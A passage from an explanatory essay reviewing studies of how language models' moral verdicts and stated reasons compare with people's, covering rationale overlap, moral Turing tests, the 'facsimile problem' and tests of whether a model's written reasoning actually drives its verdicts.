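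The three leading models matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of cases. Their reasons differed more from people's, most clearly in the deontology cases, which ask whether someone has a reasonable excuse. In one, someone asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people classified it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, but every model classified it as morally wrong.

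The same difference appeared across the deontology cases. People's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. People therefore chose "morally wrong" at most 37.9% of the time, so the models chose it at least 19 percentage points more often.

The toll-booth case is weaker evidence than it looks, because stealing a car is both morally wrong and irrelevant to the toll, and the form allowed only one classification. People and models may have read the form differently without disagreeing about the driver. Another case is harder to explain this way. Someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says no because they walked him yesterday. All three people called the excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong, even though there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog yesterday. Those models may apply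 "morally wrong" to bad excuses in general.

When people or models classified an excuse as morally right or wrong, they could also select the principles involved from a list of ten, which included avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If a person picks promise-keeping and respect while a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one-third. For questions with a single answer, the researchers used the share of answers that matched.

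| Type of reason | Two people | Two leading models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Classification of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice cases | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The overlap between people and models on deontological principles was 0.235, close to the 0.265 overlap between two people, so the low figure is not by itself evidence that models see these cases very differently from people. A broken promise can also be disrespectful and harmful, so people who agree that an act is wrong often name different principles.

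The models' reasons may still differ meaningfully from people's, even though the gap between 0.235 and 0.265 is small. Suppose half of people object to a broken promise, 30% to disrespect and 20% to harm, and each person names one reason. Two random people would give the same reason 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that always named the broken promise would match 50% of people, and one that always named harm would match 20%. The leading models' reasons were much more alike than people's. If these models had usually given the reasons most common among people, they should have overlapped with people more than people did with one another. However, the published figure pools all seven models, and the open ones may have lowered it.

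The totals for each principle suggest where the models differed from people. In the deontology cases, people named promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%, and the models named it far less. In the commonsense cases, people and models both named harm most often, but respect made up 25.7% of the leading models' reasons and 18.4% of people's. People were more likely to mention promises and honesty.

These totals come from only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background. If they shared the work equally, each made about 60 of the 300 judgments on deontology, so one person's tendency to choose "irrelevant" could noticeably change the human percentages. The study would have been much more convincing with more annotators, but it does provide decent evidence that verdicts are a poor guide to rationales. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's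 mix of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was.

### Finding the reasons without a list

An agent given a fixed list of principles doesn't have to think of the reasons itself. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and saying what further information would help. People and models wrote an answer for each part. Members of the public then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each part.

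The first experiment used 12 published cases, six models, a group of non-experts and 590 judges. For the second, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new cases without morally loaded wording and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 judges.

Kilov and colleagues gave each model a score, β, with the non-experts fixed at 0. The probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to a non-expert's is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). The table gives this probability for the first part, identifying relevant features.

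| Model | Preferred to non-experts, published cases | Preferred to non-experts, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of the five parts. On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features, but no model did significantly worse at explaining why features matter or at reaching a conclusion. Gemini was better than the non-experts at noticing missing information.

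Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard cases make models look more competent than they are, because someone has already picked out which details matter. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different cases, human answers and judges. The judges lived mostly in North America for the first experiment and in Britain for the second. Presenting the same 12 cases with and without the cues would have been a cleaner test.

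The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any part. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps the public doesn't recognise when it does. The selection of answers also put the philosophers at a disadvantage. For each case, the researchers used the best of about five or six non-expert answers but the best of only three philosophers' answers. (They used each model's first answer, so the models had it worse still.)

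The judges also did not agree very strongly about which answer was better. On average, 72–73% of them sided with the majority in each comparison. With roughly nine to twelve judges per comparison, about 61–64% would side with the majority if they all chose at random.

Seth Lazar, one of the researchers, now considers 12 cases too few. His *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases. Newer models listed the relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The two lists largely matched, although the distractions badly confused one very small model. The weakness seen in the second experiment may therefore have been temporary. But matching lists aren't necessarily right, since a model could overlook the same feature both times.

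Researchers can also score reasons against a checklist. For *MoReBench* (2025), philosophers wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging analyses of 1,000 cases. Leading models' analyses typically earned 60–75% of the available marks. When models wrote their own checklists, as described earlier, they covered most of the philosophers' points. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* reports that weak models' checklists were about as complete as strong models'. Those from Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the philosophers' content and those from the much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84%, even though Llama's analyses scored only 54%.

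Coverage is therefore a weak measure of how well a model reasons. It also doesn't penalize a model for listing too much. In a comparison of 100 cases, points found only in the models' checklists outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. Some of the extra points may be insightful, but a long list doesn't show which considerations would decide the case.

### Moral Turing tests

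A machine passes a moral Turing test if judges can't distinguish its answers to moral questions from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed the test in 2000. A machine could fail it by giving noticeably better answers than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version that addresses this problem by having judges say whose answers are morally better.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Students and GPT-4 explained why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. The researchers selected the best answers from 68 students and took GPT-4's first answer to each question. The judges were 286 American adults.

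The judges first compared the answers without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the students', and agreed with them more. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly. Only seven judges guessed unprompted that a machine had written some of the text. After the researchers told them, the judges identified GPT-4's answer about 71% of the time on average. The same ten GPT-4 answers therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the original version.

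A newer study, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), examined how judges' beliefs about who wrote an answer relate to whether they agree with it. The researchers collected answers to 60 of Greene's dilemmas from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, then showed them to 230 other people in Britain and the United States. Each judge saw about 46 answers, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and justification. Correct guesses earned a small bonus. The data are from early 2024, so the detection rates describe models that are now very old.

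Judges identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older version of GPT-3.5 and 71% for the newer one. They took long answers without typos or first-person pronouns as signs of a machine. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's answers and add spelling mistakes, the judges' accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance.

Judges also associated words about costs and benefits, such as "save" and "lives", with machines, although the models were no more consequentialist than people. In personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, the newer version accepted the harmful act less often than people did.

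In these personal dilemmas, judges agreed with the models' answers more than with people's. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, the experiment did not assign those beliefs at random, so judges could also have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them.

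The preference for the models' answers is also ambiguous, because the agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. The preference was significant only for the newer version, which nearly always rejected the harm in personal dilemmas. Judges who also opposed the harm would have raised its score by agreeing with its verdict, even if they thought little of its reasoning.

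Even if judges clearly preferred a model's justifications, that wouldn't show that the model reasons as people do. Suppose someone connects the no-force agent to a program that writes justifications. The agent refuses to push the man because pushing involves physical contact, and the program then writes an eloquent paragraph about human dignity. Judges might prefer that paragraph to anything a student wrote, or fail to recognise it as a machine's work, but dignity played no part in the verdict. Nor would recognising a machine's work show that it reasons differently from people, since a person and a machine could reason identically and differ only in how often they make spelling mistakes.

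### The facsimile problem

The facsimile problem, the worry that a model only imitates moral reasoning, is one of three challenges that Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) identify in the *Nature* paper Joshua May co-wrote. Language models are trained on many moral arguments, so a good argument from a model may be a copy of one or a blend of several. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests designed to expose imitation.

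One kind of test uses situations that are unlikely to appear in the training data and that resemble something they are not. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a father who donates sperm to help his son have a child. This looks like incest, and the child would be the son's genetic half-sibling. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents needn't be related.

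A model that rejected the donation as incest would probably be reacting to its resemblance to incest. Another model could reject it because the son might feel pressured or the child might find the family relationships confusing. Both models would give the same verdict, so the tester has to compare their reasons as well. The test also becomes less useful once researchers publish a case and explain what makes it tricky, because later models may have been trained on the explanation.

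Another proposal is to vary many details of a case, some morally relevant and some not. According to UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should therefore take account of the surprise party and ignore the day. Haas and colleagues would also repeat each case in different formats, as the rewording studies do. Because values vary across cultures, they suggest that researchers around the world may need to develop a separate test for each.

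These tests can reveal a poor imitation of moral competence but not a sufficiently good one. If a model responded correctly to every relevant change, ignored every irrelevant one and handled unfamiliar cases well, nobody could tell from its answers whether it had moral competence as defined earlier or only imitated it. In either case, it might not reach its verdicts the way people do.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

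A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before it. If the verdict comes first, the explanation after it can't have produced the verdict, although both may come from the same earlier processing. Machidon and colleagues had their models fill in a form, and their paper lists the verdict before the rationale. If the models filled it in that order without reasoning beforehand, they wrote "morally wrong" before they wrote that they rejected the driver's excuse. Machidon and colleagues accordingly treat the rationales as reasons that the models express, not as evidence of what caused the verdicts.

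If the model reasons first, its reasoning can affect the verdict, but it may still leave out something that mattered. A model that leans toward the word "no", like some that Huang tested, could write a careful argument about duties and never mention that preference. Samway and colleagues found another reason for caution, since reasoning first moved their models' stated reasons and choices in opposite directions.

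Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its verdict by editing that reasoning. Suppose a model argues that pushing the man would use him as a means, then refuses to push. Researchers can delete that argument, or replace it with one about saving five lives, and have the model continue from there. If the model still refuses every time, the original argument probably didn't determine the verdict. If it now chooses to push, the argument can at least affect the verdict.

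A related test is to falsely tell the model that it chose to push and ask it why. If it defends this choice as fluently as it would have defended its real one, its fluency is evidence that it is good at writing defences, not of how it chooses. Lazar observes that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem.

One reply is that people do this too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In Stanford's *Moral evaluations* class notes, one participant asks whether people could prove their competence by the standard that Haas and colleagues set for models.

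Several human studies described earlier are consistent with this reply. Three of Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's four groups responded to the distinction between means and side effects without endorsing it, and many of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed couldn't say how much each feature of a patient counted. Aharoni and colleagues are similarly cautious about their judges' explanations of how they recognised GPT-4. About 70% of the judges cited word choice and about 70% cited length, but they gave these explanations only after learning that a computer had written half of the answers.

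People may also come up with their reasons after reaching a verdict, so it is unfair to dismiss a model's reasons merely because it may have done the same. This also weakens the human side of the comparison, since an overlap of 0.235 may describe how people and models justify their verdicts rather than how they reach them. Even if both come up with reasons later, a person's intuition and a model's computation can still be different processes.

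Justifications are worth comparing even if they didn't cause the model's verdicts. If a model tells someone that an excuse is bad because the speaker is a thief, when the real problem is that the excuse is irrelevant, the advice is misleading even if the verdict is correct. People can also challenge a stated reason, which they can't do with a bare verdict. For these purposes, the reason should be a good one that people can recognise, while a researcher who wants to predict what the model will do in the next case needs to know whether the reason caused the verdict.

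### Evidence about the process

Researchers can learn more about how a model reaches a verdict by asking for the judgments that might lead to it. They could give a model a set of cases like the loop and ask in separate sessions whether each death is needed to save the others, whether the man intends it, and whether he should act. If the model says he should not act mainly in the cases where it also says the death is needed, it may be using the distinction between means and side effects. Separate sessions are needed because an earlier answer can influence a later one. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own design, where a poor list of relevant features would also affect the reasons and conclusion that follow.

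Intermediate judgments are especially useful for ruling out an explanation. In most of Chu and colleagues' published crash stories, for example, the models' ratings of intention showed that intention was not the source of their harsher verdicts on driverless cars, however the models might have explained those verdicts. A match between a model's intermediate judgments and its verdict is less conclusive, because the model could reach the verdict first and adjust its other answers to fit.

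Patterns across many responses, such as how long people take and how their answers change under time pressure, provide another kind of evidence. Bretz and Sun used response times to compare their two models of trolley judgments. A language model has no direct equivalent of response time. To use the amount of reasoning it writes instead, a researcher would first have to show that it writes more on the cases that people find hard, because training also affects how much a model writes.

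Consistency between choices is easier to compare. Lazar describes an experiment with 100 "ladders", each made of seven statements that differ in one important amount, such as the number of people who benefit. The researchers had models choose between each statement and 30 unrelated alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model that gives weight to the amount should choose the statement more often as the amount increases. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a model that hadn't been trained as an assistant scored 10%. Some of the remaining inconsistency could be noise. If a model's true chance of choosing a statement is 50%, the share of times it does so over 20 comparisons has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which could easily put two neighbouring statements in the wrong order.

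Lazar argues that if a model's judgments have to fit together, we have more reason to believe that its justifications reflect how it reaches them. This seems right up to a point, since a model that makes up a new principle for every case will soon contradict itself. But the counting agent is coherent, and it would remain so if someone attached a program that justified all its verdicts by appeal to God's commands, which play no part in how it reaches them.

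The most direct evidence of a model's reasons would come from its internal activity. Researchers could look for a pattern that distinguishes deaths that are a means from deaths that are a side effect, then alter that pattern while the model judges the footbridge case. If the model switches from refusing to push the man to pushing him, and the same change has no effect on cases where nobody's death is a means, the model was probably using the distinction. If its answer stays the same, it may have encoded the distinction without using it. Researchers would need to repeat the test on many cases, because a crude alteration can disrupt a model's answers for unrelated reasons.

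Even then, researchers would know only how the model reached its verdict. Nobody can alter one idea in a person's brain with similar precision, so researchers have to infer the human process from verdicts, response times, brain scans and the effects of distraction. They would be comparing a mechanism in a model with a theory about people, and psychologists still disagree about which theory is correct for the footbridge dilemma.
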